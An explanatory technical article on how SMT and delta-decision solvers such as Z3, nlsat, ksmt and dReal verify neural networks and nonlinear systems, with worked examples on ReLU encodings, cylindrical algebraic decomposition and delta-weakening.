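# SMT and delta-decision solvers for verifying neural networks and nonlinear systems

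## How a safety question becomes a satisfiability question

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true, when the formula's basic statements belong to a mathematical theory such as arithmetic over the real numbers. Researchers use programs called SMT solvers to prove that a piece of software, a controlled physical system or a trained neural network never does something its designers have ruled out. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) credits Pulina and Tacchella with the first encoding of a neural network as constraints for this purpose, in 2010.

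Testing cannot provide such a proof when the inputs are real numbers, because there are infinitely many of them and each test covers only one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the speeds and courses of two aircraft as input and scores every possible advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. One requirement is that the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 1,500 when the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is flying fast. Infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed meet these conditions.

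The way round is to look for a violation. Write X for the set of inputs under consideration, f for the network, and Safe(y) for the condition on its output. Then two statements are exact opposites:

- for every x in X, Safe(f(x)) holds;
- for some x in X, Safe(f(x)) fails.

The first is the safety claim, and the second is a question for an SMT solver. In the ACAS Xu case, the solver searches for a distant, slow intruder whose "clear of conflict" score is at least 1,500. Engineers can replay any concrete encounter it finds, and if it proves that none exists, the safety claim holds for the whole region.

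### Formulas, theories and answers

An atom is a statement, such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, that is true or false once its variables have values. A formula joins atoms with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The theory defines what the symbols mean. In real arithmetic, for example, + is ordinary addition and every variable stands for a real number. The variables are symbolic, so the solver must consider their whole range, whereas a test fixes each one to a single number.

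A formula is sat if some assignment of values makes it true, and unsat if none does. (Logicians call a satisfying assignment a "model", which is unrelated to a machine learning model.) A solver can also fail to decide which is the case. *NeuralSAT*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes a network verifier of the same name that can return unsat, sat, unknown or timeout, and only unsat proves the property.

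*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) asks whether, for a given network N and condition P, there are an input x and an output y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) holds. To prove safety, the user puts the *unsafe* outcome into P, so "satisfiable" means that the system can fail. Newcomers easily get this backwards because "satisfiable" sounds like good news.

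A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always settles the question. Neither property implies the other. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but not complete. Isac and colleagues also require a sound algorithm to be right when it answers sat, and they call an algorithm complete if it terminates on every query. The difference between the two definitions of soundness matters for tools that approximate, because many of them give unsat answers that are proofs but sat answers that may be false alarms. The weaker definition is enough for a safety proof.

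### The DPLL(T) loop

Many SMT solvers divide the work between two programs. A SAT solver handles the logical structure, treating each atom as either true or false and ignoring the numbers inside it. A theory solver handles the numbers, but it accepts only a list of atoms that must all hold together. The loop that connects the two is called DPLL(T), after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose algorithm searches for truth values. The T stands for the theory.

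The SAT solver takes a set of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause consists of atoms or negated atoms joined by "or". Rewriting a formula into clauses by distributing "or" over "and" can make it exponentially longer. Tseitin's transformation avoids this by giving each subformula a new variable, which keeps the result proportional in size to the original.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* works through the loop on a small formula:

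x ≥ 10 ∧ (x < 0 ∨ y ≥ 0)

1. The solver replaces the atoms with switches p, q and r, and the formula becomes p ∧ (q ∨ r).
2. The SAT solver looks for truth values. The clause p stands alone, so p must be true. Nothing forces the next choice, and the SAT solver guesses that q is true, which satisfies both clauses.
3. The theory solver translates the switches back into x ≥ 10 and x < 0 and finds that no number meets both.
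4. The conflict becomes a new clause, ¬p ∨ ¬q: these two atoms cannot hold together.
5. The SAT solver starts again with three clauses. Now p forces q to be false, and that forces r to be true. The theory solver checks the corresponding atoms and returns x = 10, y = 0. The answer is sat.

If the SAT solver had run out of truth values to propose, the answer would have been unsat. That answer would be correct because any numbers that satisfy the original formula also produce truth values that satisfy all the clauses, including the learned ones. The loop must end because n atoms have at most 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, and every conflict removes at least one of them. But this argument assumes that the theory solver always returns a correct verdict on the list it receives. For linear constraints, Katz and colleagues meet this assumption with the simplex method, a standard linear programming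 algorithm that is sound and complete for conjunctions of linear atoms. The assumption is much harder to meet for nonlinear constraints.

A learned clause can rule out many combinations at once. The clause ¬p ∨ ¬q excludes every combination in which p and q are both true, which is a quarter of all combinations however many other atoms the formula has. Shorter clauses exclude more combinations, so current solvers analyse each conflict to find a small set of atoms that caused it. In *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, Bjørner and Nachmanson call this version of the loop CDCL(T), for conflict-driven clause learning. The default engine of Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research, uses it.

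### A network as a list of constraints

A neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Katz and colleagues give each neuron two variables, one for the sum before the activation and one for the value after it. If a is the sum and h the value that the next layer receives, the first constraint is an equation:

a = w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ + b

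Training has already fixed the weights w and the constant b, so the equation only multiplies unknowns by known numbers. It is linear. For a network with ReLU activations, where h = max(0, a), the second constraint is a disjunction with one side for each linear piece of the function:

(a > 0 ∧ h = a) ∨ (a ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0)

The formula for the network is the conjunction of all these constraints, and its length grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. The formula is exact, because every run of the network corresponds to a satisfying assignment and vice versa. The user then adds to it the condition on the inputs and the negation of the condition on the outputs.

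The disjunctions cause nearly all the difficulty. Without them the problem would be a linear program, solvable in polynomial time, but n ReLUs can split it into as many as 2ⁿ linear programs. NeuralSAT explicitly follows DPLL(T). Its Boolean variables record whether each neuron is active (a > 0) or inactive, and its theory solver checks whether the choices so far are compatible with the property.

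The same format also works for properties unlike the one in the ACAS Xu example. To check that an image classifier is robust, the user looks for an image in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its value in a given picture, but "dog" scores at least as high as "cat". Other properties compare two runs of the network, so the user writes the network into the formula twice, with separate variables. For example, to show that a predicted house price never falls as the floor area rises, the user looks for two houses where the larger has the lower predicted price.

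The activation function tanh has no linear pieces, so no finite case split captures it exactly. It is a quotient of exponentials,

tanh(a) = (exp(a) − exp(−a)) / (exp(a) + exp(−a)),

and exp is a transcendental function, meaning that it satisfies no polynomial equation. One option is to leave tanh in the formula and find a solver that accepts it. The other is to enclose it between steps. The textbook does this for the sigmoid, a close relative of tanh, and the same recipe works here because tanh always increases. With break points at −1, 0 and 1 the constraints are:

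- if a ≤ −1, then −1 < h ≤ −0.76;
- if −1 < a ≤ 0, then −0.77 < h ≤ 0;
- if 0 < a ≤ 1, then 0 < h ≤ 0.77;
- if a > 1, then 0.76 < h < 1.

These constraints are linear, and they allow every input-output pair of tanh along with many that tanh never produces. An unsat answer therefore still proves safety, but a sat answer may be spurious. For example, tanh(a) stays below 0.5 for a between 0 and 0.2, since tanh(0.2) is about 0.20. But the steps permit a = 0.1 with h = 0.7, so the solver reports a violation that cannot occur. Adding break points shrinks the error but gives the solver more cases to check.

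The limits also have to be rounded outward. Since tanh(1) is about 0.762, the upper limit on the third line rounds up to 0.77 and the lower limit on the fourth rounds down to 0.76. The textbook's sigmoid example gets this wrong. It gives 0.73 as the upper limit for inputs up to 1, but the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.731. Read strictly, that limit excludes some values the sigmoid can take, which makes the proof unsound.

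### A running example

A network small enough to write out in full has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]

The claim is that y stays below 2.5. At the input (1, 1) the output is 2, and at (0.5, −0.5) it is 1. Both tests pass and neither proves anything about the rest of the square. The negated claim, with a₁ and a₂ for the sums and h₁ and h₂ for the values after the ReLUs, is this formula:

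```
  −1 ≤ x₁  ∧  x₁ ≤ 1  ∧  −1 ≤ x₂  ∧  x₂ ≤ 1
∧ a₁ = x₁ + x₂
∧ a₂ = x₁ − x₂
∧ ( (a₁ > 0 ∧ h₁ = a₁)  ∨  (a₁ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) )
∧ ( (a₂ > 0 ∧ h₂ = a₂)  ∨  (a₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) )
∧ y = h₁ + h₂
∧ y ≥ 2.5
```

The first line describes the input region, the last describes the unsafe outcome, and the lines between them describe the network. The formula has seven variables, but x₁ and x₂ determine the other five. An unsat result would prove the claim for every point of the square, and a sat result would come with a counterexample. A solver can split the formula into cases, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, or cut the square into smaller boxes and bound y on each.

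If the two neurons used tanh, the equations h₁ = tanh(a₁) and h₂ = tanh(a₂) would replace the disjunctions. The formula would be shorter and have no branches, but it would belong to a harder theory.

### From linear constraints to differential equations

The difficulty of deciding a formula depends first on which operations its atoms contain. Linear real arithmetic allows multiplying an unknown by a fixed number, but not by another unknown. Deciding linear formulas with arbitrary "ands" and "ors" is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every instance, but solvers can handle large formulas in practice. An alternative is mixed integer linear programming, which encodes the disjunctions with variables restricted to 0 or 1. The advantage of SMT is that one formula can combine several theories, which helps when, for instance, a network is part of ordinary code that handles text.

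Nonlinear real arithmetic allows products of unknowns, and the best known algorithms for it take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Encoding a ReLU network does not require it, but encoding the property to be proved may. In the textbook's example, a network predicts a pendulum's next state, and the user wants to prove that the predicted energy never exceeds the present energy. Kinetic energy contains the square of the angular velocity, so the formula is polynomial even if the network is piecewise linear.

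Transcendental functions such as exp, sin and tanh come next in difficulty. No algorithm can decide every formula once sine is allowed, and whether one can when only exp is allowed has been an open question since the 1950s. Differential equations are harder still. They arise when a claim concerns a physical process in continuous time, because the state after one second is then a function of the starting state that usually has no closed formula. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) shows that even a relaxed version of the problem, which tolerates small numerical errors, is NP-complete with exponentials and trigonometric functions. Adding differential equations makes it PSPACE-complete, which most complexity theorists believe to be harder.

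Z3 and dReal cover different parts of this range. Z3 computes exactly. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a page of the official Z3 guide, lists solvers for linear and polynomial constraints over the reals, but none for constraints with transcendental functions or differential equations. According to the page, Z3 may return unknown or run forever on nonlinear constraints. dReal is based on the theory of Gao and colleagues, which allows all four kinds of constraint if every variable has a bounded range. In exchange, it replaces sat with the weaker answer delta-sat, which allows for a numerical error that the user chooses.

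| Constraints | Example | Z3 | Theory behind dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Polynomial | x₁² + x₂² < 1 | Yes, but it may not finish | Yes |
| With transcendental functions | h = tanh(a) | Not listed | Yes |
| With differential equations | x(1), where dx/dt = −sin x | Not listed | Yes, if the equations are Lipschitz-continuous |

Lipschitz continuity here means that the rate of change on the right-hand side cannot jump or steepen without limit as the state varies. The running example with ReLUs belongs in the first row, and either solver suits it. With tanh it belongs in the third row, where the options are to use dReal or to use a step approximation that lets Z3 handle the formula.

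## Exact solving in Z3 and where it stops

Z3 uses the simplex method for linear constraints and a combination of methods for polynomial ones. It computes with exact numbers throughout, storing fractions with numerators and denominators of any size. This makes it slower than ordinary linear programming software, but rounding errors cannot affect the answer.

### Linear constraints

Z3 first gives every sum in the formula its own variable. For example, the atom x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3 becomes the equation s = x₁ + 2x₂ and the bound s ≤ 3. The equations always hold, so the SAT solver's choices only add or remove bounds.

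Simplex divides the variables into independent ones, which it can set freely within their bounds, and dependent ones, whose values follow from the equations. If a dependent variable falls outside its bounds, simplex looks in that variable's equation for an independent variable that can still move in the right direction, and the two swap roles. Simplex returns sat once every variable is within its bounds, or unsat if some variable is out of bounds and nothing in its equation can move to correct it.

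In the running example with both neurons active, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₁. Simplex starts at x₁ = 0 and y = 0, which violates y ≥ 2.5. It swaps the two variables and sets y to 2.5, which makes x₁ equal to 1.25. This breaks the bound x₁ ≤ 1, and x₁ can only decrease if y does, but y is already at its lower bound. The case is therefore unsat, and the solver can read from the equation where simplex got stuck that y ≥ 2.5, x₁ ≤ 1 and the two activation choices cannot hold together. The conflict clause contains these atoms and leaves out the bounds on x₂. In the other three cases y equals x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, none of which can exceed 2, so the formula is unsat and the claim is proved.

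### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Simplex cannot handle a product of two unknowns. Alfred Tarski proved that a general decision procedure exists for polynomial constraints over the real numbers, but his procedure was far too slow to use. In 1975 George Collins found a much faster one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD). Whether a constraint such as p < 0 holds depends only on the sign of p, so CAD divides space into finitely many connected cells on which every polynomial in the problem has a constant sign. The solver then needs to test only one point per cell.

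A small case, from the conference slides of Jovanović and de Moura (2012), *Solving Nonlinear Arithmetic*, asks for x and y with

x² + y² < 1 and xy > 1.

The first step is projection, which removes y. It finds the values of x at which the arrangement of the two curves above them can change:

- The circle x² + y² = 1 begins and ends where x² − 1 = 0.
- The hyperbola xy = 1 runs off to infinity where x = 0.
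- The two curves could cross only where x⁴ − x² + 1 = 0, which comes from substituting y = 1/x into the equation of the circle. This polynomial equals (x² − ½)² + ¾, so it is never zero.

The points −1, 0 and 1 cut the x-axis into seven cells. The second step, lifting, takes one value of x from each cell and looks for a y.

| Cell | Test value of x | x² + y² < 1 requires | xy > 1 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
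| x < −1 | −2 | y² < −3, impossible | y < −1/2 |
| x = −1 | −1 | y² < 0, impossible | y < −1 |
| −1 < x < 0 | −1/2 | y between −0.87 and 0.87 | y < −2 |
| x = 0 | 0 | y between −1 and 1 | 0 > 1, impossible |
| 0 < x < 1 | 1/2 | y between −0.87 and 0.87 | y > 2 |
| x = 1 | 1 | y² < 0, impossible | y > 1 |
| x > 1 | 2 | y² < −3, impossible | y > 1/2 |

No row allows any value of y, so the answer is unsat. Each result holds for the whole cell because the limits on y can appear, vanish or change order only at −1, 0 or 1. The complete decomposition also cuts the vertical line above each test value wherever the line meets a curve, which makes 35 cells in the plane.

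### Where the doubly exponential cost comes from

With more variables, CAD has to repeat the projection until only one variable is left. Each round needs a new polynomial for every pair of surfaces, to locate where they meet, and one for the turning points of each surface. Ten polynomials therefore produce 45 from pairs and 10 from single surfaces, or 55. The next round can produce 1,540 and the one after that 1,186,570, and a problem with only four variables needs all three rounds. The degrees also grow, because eliminating a variable from two polynomials of degree d in each variable can give one of degree 2d². Degree 2 can become 8, then 128, then 32,768.

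Each round roughly squares both numbers. Squaring a number n − 1 times raises it to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the exponent grows exponentially with the number of variables n. This is why CAD takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. *Solving Non-linear Arithmetic*, the paper by Jovanović and de Moura that accompanies the slides, describes the growth of the projection sets as a key obstacle to using CAD on larger problems.

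In theory, the satisfiability problem itself is easier than this. It is NP-hard, because x(x − 1) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, and with three such variables x + y + z > 0 acts as an "or". But John Canny proved in 1988 that it lies in PSPACE, and several algorithms from the late 1980s take only singly exponential time. Solvers still use CAD because methods based on it are "far superior" in practice, according to slides by Jovanović and de Moura.

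### Building only the cells the search needs

A full CAD projects every polynomial before it tests any points. The nlsat procedure of Jovanović and de Moura, which Z3 includes, tries values first and projects only after a conflict. It belongs to a family of methods called MCSAT (model-constructing satisfiability calculus). *DNLSAT* (2024), which describes a variant of nlsat, explains that MCSAT methods assign numbers directly to the arithmetic variables, while CDCL(T) assigns truth values to atoms. nlsat assigns both in a single search.

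On the example, a run could begin like this:

1. The solver chooses x = −2.
2. It looks for a y and finds that the first constraint would need y² < −3. The constraint xy > 1 plays no part in this conflict.
3. It projects only the polynomial x² + y² − 1, which gives x² − 1. The value −2 lies in the cell x < −1.
4. It learns the clause "x ≥ −1, or x² + y² < 1 is false". This rules out the whole cell.
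5. It chooses x = 1/2 and finds that y would have to be below 0.87 and above 2. This conflict involves both constraints, so the solver projects both and rules out 0 < x < 1.

The search continues until no cell is left. With two constraints, the solver avoids little work, because it still has to exclude all seven cells. In a larger problem, a typical conflict involves only a few constraints, and the solver never has to project the others. It can also make each projection smaller. Standard CAD must allow for coefficients that become zero somewhere in space, but nlsat can check which coefficients are zero at the variables' current values.

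The slides give two more examples of how the solver uses a conflict. In the first, it has chosen x = y = 0.75 and finds no z with x² + y² + z² < 1. The learned clause excludes every point with −1 < x < 1 and y > √(1 − x²), which is the whole region above the upper half of the unit circle. In the second, the solver has chosen x = 0, y = 2 and z = 1, and finds no w with xw = 1. This conflict doesn't depend on y or z, so the solver backtracks directly to its choice of x.

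Learned clauses can contain atoms that were not in the original formula, such as x ≥ −1 above. The usual argument that DPLL(T) terminates assumes a fixed list of atoms, so it no longer applies. Jovanović and de Moura prove that nlsat always terminates with a correct answer if all its new atoms come from some finite set, and they use CAD to build explanations that meet this condition. So nlsat is complete for polynomial constraints, although it may still have to build an enormous number of cells on a hard problem.

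Solving exactly also makes the arithmetic harder. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) points out that nlsat may choose irrational values, so the solver has to calculate with algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials. For instance, it can store √2 as the polynomial x² − 2 and the interval (1, 2), which contains only one of the polynomial's roots. Such calculations take polynomial time, but according to the slides, the procedure "dies" in them. One slide shows a polynomial of degree 532 with coefficients more than a hundred digits long.

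Developers are still working on the projection step. Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* list a method in version 4.13.1 that projects around a single sample point, a new "level-wise" algorithm in 4.15.5, and linear approximations of cells in 5.0.0. *SC-Square* (2022), an overview of work that joins computer algebra with satisfiability checking, describes another approach, cylindrical algebraic coverings, which reuses CAD techniques within the traditional SMT framework.

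According to the Z3 developers, nlsat can run alone on polynomial formulas or be called by the default engine as an "end-game solver". The default engine limits the effort it spends on these calls, which helps explain why Z3 may return unknown on polynomial constraints even though it contains a complete method for them. nlsat is also guaranteed only to answer eventually, which may take longer than the user is willing to wait.

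### Replacing products with linear facts

Microsoft lists incremental linearization as a second method for polynomial constraints, besides CAD. Z3 replaces each product with a new variable and gives the resulting linear formula to simplex. In the example, u replaces x², v replaces y² and w replaces xy, so the constraints become u + v < 1 and w > 1. If the linear formula were unsat, the original would be too, because the replacement only removes restrictions. But simplex can return x = y = u = v = 0 and w = 2. Since xy = 0, w should also be 0, so Z3 adds a linear fact about multiplication that rules out this assignment and solves again.

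Eight facts are enough for this case:

- u ≥ 0, u ≥ 2x − 1 and u ≥ −2x − 1;
- v ≥ 0, v ≥ 2y − 1 and v ≥ −2y − 1;
- if x ≤ 1 and y ≥ −1, then w ≤ 1 − x + y;
- if x ≥ −1 and y ≤ 1, then w ≤ 1 + x − y.

The line 2x − 1 is tangent to the curve x² at x = 1 and lies below it everywhere else. The last two facts hold because (x − 1)(y + 1) and (x + 1)(y − 1) cannot be positive in the stated ranges. The first six facts and u + v < 1 together imply that x and y lie between −1 and 1. Both "if" conditions are then true, and adding the resulting inequalities gives w ≤ 1, which contradicts w > 1. A solver might need more rounds to find a sufficient set of facts, but it would never have to compute a projection.

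Incremental linearization does not decide every formula. On x² = 2, simplex returns only rational numbers, and none of them squares to 2. Each new tangent leads to a slightly better approximation, so the loop never ends. A solver can combine the method with nlsat, which finds √2 exactly.

The same idea works for functions that are not polynomials. The curve of exp never falls below its tangents, so the tangent at 0 gives the valid linear bound exp(x) ≥ 1 + x. At any other rational point a, exp(a) is irrational, so the solver has to round the tangent line downward to keep the bound valid.

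### What happens to exp, sin and tanh

Z3's guide describes no solver for these functions. Z3's support for powers is also limited. *Purify arith tactic* (De Moura, 2011) documents a preprocessing step that can remove a power only if the exponent is a rational number, so it accepts x³ but not 2ˣ. According to Z3's release notes, recent versions can calculate exactly with the constants π and e, but this does not provide the function exp.

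A user can still declare tanh as a function symbol with no fixed meaning. Z3 can then interpret the symbol as any function, including one with tanh(0) = 7. An unsat answer therefore also holds for the real tanh, but a sat answer gives very little information about it unless the user adds constraints that closely restrict the function, such as the steps described earlier.

Other solvers accept more functions. The SMT solver cvc5 supports exp, sin, cos and tan, according to its *Theory Reference*, but it does not always decide formulas that contain them. In *LLM2Cert*, by Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), a language model proposes certificates, which are functions whose properties imply that a system is stable or safe, and solvers try to prove those properties. One condition contained cos x₁, with x₁ ranging over all real numbers. Z3 and Yices do not support cosine, dReal needs bounded variables,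 and cvc5 reached its 30-second time limit. The language model proved the condition in the proof assistant Lean on its third attempt, using simple inequalities such as 1 + cos x₁ ≥ 0. SMT solvers alone left unresolved 22 of the 81 certificates that the full system verified.

### What an exact method could ever decide

Better engineering would not remove all of these limits, because sine makes the problem undecidable. With sine, a formula can describe the integers. The constraints 3 < p < 4 and sin(p) = 0 force p to equal π, and sin(pn) = 0 then holds exactly when n is an integer. A program that decided all such formulas could also decide which polynomial equations have integer solutions, and no program can do that. A solver may still succeed on many individual formulas.

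Sigmoid and tanh need only exp. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and exp, and the question is still open. Isac and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to whether exact verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common activation function defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

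One direction has a short proof. Suppose an algorithm for Tarski's problem exists. The equation y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x), and similar equations describe tanh and NLReLU. We can therefore rewrite any question about the network as one the algorithm can decide.

The other direction starts from a verifier for these networks and uses it to answer Tarski's question. The difficulty is that a network multiplies unknowns only by fixed weights, whereas Tarski's formulas can multiply them by each other. Isac and colleagues get round this by constructing the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

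ln(x) = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

A formula can express the inverses by introducing an unknown a and requiring sigmoid(a) = x. For x above 1, ln(x) is NLReLU(x − 1). Logarithms can then be used to express multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b) for positive numbers, and a split by sign covers the rest. Tarski's statements can include "for every x", while a verifier only decides whether some x exists. This difference is not an obstacle, because Macintyre and Wilkie had already proved that it is enough to decide statements about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and that an algorithm can rewrite each of those as a claim that some values exist.

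The paper's abstract emphasises sigmoid and tanh, but the second direction depends on NLReLU. For networks without it, the proof shows only that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable. A negative answer would leave the question open for these networks. Verification might also be decidable for restricted designs, and the paper cites an earlier proof of this for sigmoidal networks with one hidden layer. Exact verification of ReLU networks is decidable, since it is NP-complete.

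Allowing a small error makes the problem decidable for smooth activation functions as well. Earlier work had shown that finding a network's largest output to within a chosen tolerance is NP-complete when the activation functions are Lipschitz-continuous, as ReLU and sigmoid are. Isac and colleagues connect this result to general safety properties by building the property into the network. Suppose two neurons have outputs p and q. The expression

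−ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q)

is at least 0 exactly when p and q both are, so it acts as an "and". For "not", they add an input t that must be positive: p is negative exactly when −t − p ≥ 0 for some such t. Repeating these steps turns any property made of linear atoms into the question of whether one output can reach 0. The network grows only in proportion to its original size and the length of the property.

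This result allows a tolerance in the final output of the enlarged network. Gao and colleagues' relaxation, which is also decidable on bounded ranges, instead allows an error in every constraint, including the equation for each neuron. Isac and colleagues consider allowing error at every neuron the more intuitive way to approximate verification, and leave the relation between the two versions to future work.

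## What a delta-satisfiable answer means

dReal answers either unsat or delta-sat. An unsat answer concerns the formula the user wrote, but a delta-sat answer concerns a slightly looser one.

### The weakened formula and the two answers

Gao and colleagues first rewrite the user's formula so that every variable has a bounded range and every atom is an equation f(x) = 0. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from 0 to some number above the largest value of g. "Not equal" becomes "less than or greater than". They then choose a positive rational number δ and replace each equation f(x) = 0 with

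|f(x)| ≤ δ.

The result is the delta-weakening. The ranges of the original variables stay exact, and the inequality above becomes g(x) ≥ −δ. The weakening is satisfiable exactly when some constants between −δ and δ, one for each equation, can replace the zeros on the right-hand side and give a formula with a solution.

A procedure is delta-complete if it always terminates with a correct one of these two answers:

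- unsat: the original formula has no solution;
- delta-sat: the delta-weakening has a solution.

Every solution of the original also solves the weakening, so at least one answer is always correct. Both are correct if the original has no solution but the weakening has one, and the solver may then return either. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, a companion paper, call this case the "grey area". The equation x² + 1 = 0 falls into it when δ is 1:

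| Formula, with x in [−1, 1] | Solutions | Solutions of the weakening, δ = 1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 0.25 = 0 | x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 | Many | delta-sat |
| x² + 1 = 0 | None | x = 0 | unsat or delta-sat |
| x² + 2 = 0 | None | None | unsat |

For any δ below 1, the weakening of x² + 1 = 0 has no solution either, and the solver must return unsat.

### A procedure that always finishes

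Gao and colleagues prove that delta-complete procedures exist by describing one. It is far too slow to use, but it is simple:

1. Rescale every variable so that it runs from 0 to 1.
2. Find a distance ε such that moving each variable by less than ε changes every function in the formula by less than δ/4. A rule that supplies such a distance for any desired accuracy is called a uniform modulus of continuity. "Uniform" means that the same distance works everywhere in the domain.
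3. Lay a grid with spacing ε over the domain, so that every point lies within ε of a grid point.
4. At each grid point, calculate every function with an error below δ/8. An equation passes if the calculated value lies strictly between −δ/2 and δ/2. Combine the results using the formula's "ands" and "ors".
5. Return delta-sat if the whole formula passes at some grid point, and unsat otherwise.

Suppose the formula passes at a grid point. The true values of the equations that passed are less than δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8 away from zero, so the point solves the weakening. (If it lies on an excluded end of an open range, a point just inside the range will do, because the functions are continuous.)

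Now suppose the formula fails at every grid point. Each grid point then has a clause in which every equation misses zero by at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8. Moving less than ε from the grid point changes the values by less than δ/4, so these equations still miss zero by more than δ/8, and the clause fails throughout that neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods cover the whole domain, so the original formula has no solution.

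For x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1] with δ = 1, a grid of 17 points spaced 1/8 apart is fine enough even without rescaling. Every calculated value is above 7/8, so the procedure returns unsat, even though the weakening has a solution. For x² + 0.3 = 0, it returns delta-sat because the calculated value at x = 0 is below 0.425. Both answers are correct by the definition.

An exact procedure would have to distinguish zero from a tiny nonzero value, which no approximation can do in general. The relaxed procedure only compares an approximation with δ/2. When the value is close to that threshold, both answers are correct, so an error in the comparison does not matter. *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* (Brauße, Korovin and colleagues, 2021) also attributes decidability to this overlap between the answers.

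Their solver, ksmt, avoids building the grid. It chooses a value for every variable and calculates each nonlinear function to within δ/4. A constraint f ≥ 0 passes if the calculated value is at least −δ/2. Otherwise f is below −δ/4, so it stays negative in a small box around the point, and the solver learns a clause that excludes the box. Each new point must therefore be at least a minimum distance from every earlier point that failed, and a bounded domain can contain only finitely many such points.

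Finding a uniform modulus can itself take a lot of computation, because it may require exploring a function over its whole domain. Brauße and colleagues therefore also give a version that computes each box's size from the function's behaviour at the current point. For example, between 0 and 100 the slope of x² rises from 0 to 200, so the solver can exclude much larger boxes near 0. dReal instead uses interval constraint propagation, which shrinks and splits boxes.

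### Why the ranges must be bounded and the functions continuous

Bounded ranges keep the grid finite and ensure that one spacing works everywhere. On the whole real line, no single ε would keep the change in x² below δ/4, because the slope of x² grows without limit. Each function must also be defined at the ends of the ranges, which excludes 1/x for 0 < x ≤ 1.

The functions must be computable, meaning that a program can calculate f(x) to any accuracy from sufficiently good approximations of x. Polynomials, exp, sin and the solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations are all computable. Computable functions are always continuous. The program reads only finitely many digits of x before it produces an output, so nearby numbers must have nearby values. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 is not computable, because a program that has read finitely many zeros of 0.000… cannot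 determine whether x is slightly negative. The proof needs continuity because a function with jumps could be zero between two grid points and far from zero at both.

Users can still model a controller that switches at a threshold by writing its branches as a disjunction:

(x ≥ 0 ∧ u = 1) ∨ (x < 0 ∧ u = −1)

The weakening blurs the switch, however. When x is within δ of 0, both branches are available.

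*δ-Decidability over the Reals* shows that the proof needs both the relaxation and the bounds. In a slightly simplified version of the argument, a number a is defined for any given program as 2⁻ᵗ if the program halts after t steps, and 0 if it never halts. Running the program for k steps gives a to within 2⁻ᵏ, so a is computable. But an exact test of a = 0 would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A delta-complete procedure can stop running the program once the remaining uncertainty is well below δ.

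The relaxation no longer helps when the variable x is unbounded. The equation ax = 1 has a solution exactly when a is not 0. If a is 0, the weakening also has no solution for δ below 1. Only one answer is therefore correct for each value of a, and a solver that always gave it would again solve the halting problem.

These arguments add specially constructed numbers to the theory. The earlier proof for sine needs no such numbers, but its variable n is unbounded. In 2012 Gao and colleagues thought it plausible that exact satisfiability is also undecidable for bounded formulas with only addition, multiplication and sine, but they left the question open.

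### How hard the relaxed problem is

The grid has exponentially many points, but each can be written down in few digits. If the formula contains only polynomials, exp and sin, a computer can check a grid point in polynomial time. This puts the problem in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. When Gao and colleagues describe a machine that "randomly picks" the point, they mean the nondeterministic guess in the definition of NP, not a probabilistic choice.

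The result applies to classes of formulas with uniform bounds. All variables must lie in one fixed interval, and every equation must use a function from one fixed finite set. The finite set prevents unlimited nesting, which can exponentially increase the computation needed to evaluate a function. For example, exp(exp(exp(exp(1)))) has more than 1.6 million digits before the decimal point. The paper treats the restriction as technical, because the set can include whatever compositions an application needs.

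The problem is also NP-hard, because it can express Boolean satisfiability. In the encoding from the companion paper, a number x between −2 and 2 represents each Boolean variable p. The atom x > 0 stands for p, and −x > 1 stands for "not p". The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p becomes

(x > 0 ∨ y > 0) ∧ (−x > 1) ∧ (x > 0 ∨ −x > 1) ∧ (y > 0 ∨ −y > 1).

One solution is x = −1.5 and y = 1, which makes p false and q true. With δ = 0.1, the two atoms for p weaken to x > −0.1 and x < −0.9. No number satisfies both, so the weakening has a solution only if the Boolean formula has one. The same holds for every δ below 1/2. There is no grey area here, and a delta-complete solver has to solve the Boolean problem correctly. (The main paper prints a variant that requires x to be 0 or 1 but also below 0 or above 1. It works once ≤ and ≥ replace the strict inequalities.)

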